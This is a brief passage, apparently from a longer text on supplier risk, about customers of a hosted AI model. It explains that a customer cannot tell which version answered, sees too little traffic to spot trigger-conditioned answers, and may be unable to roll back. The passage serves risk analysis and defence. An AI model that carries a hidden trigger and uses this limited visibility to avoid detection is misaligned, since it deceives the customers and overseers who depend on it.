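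A customer using a supplier's model can't be sure which version answered a given request. It also sees only its own traffic, so it may never receive enough triggered answers to notice a pattern. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the customer can't roll back and needs a second supplier or its own model to take over.
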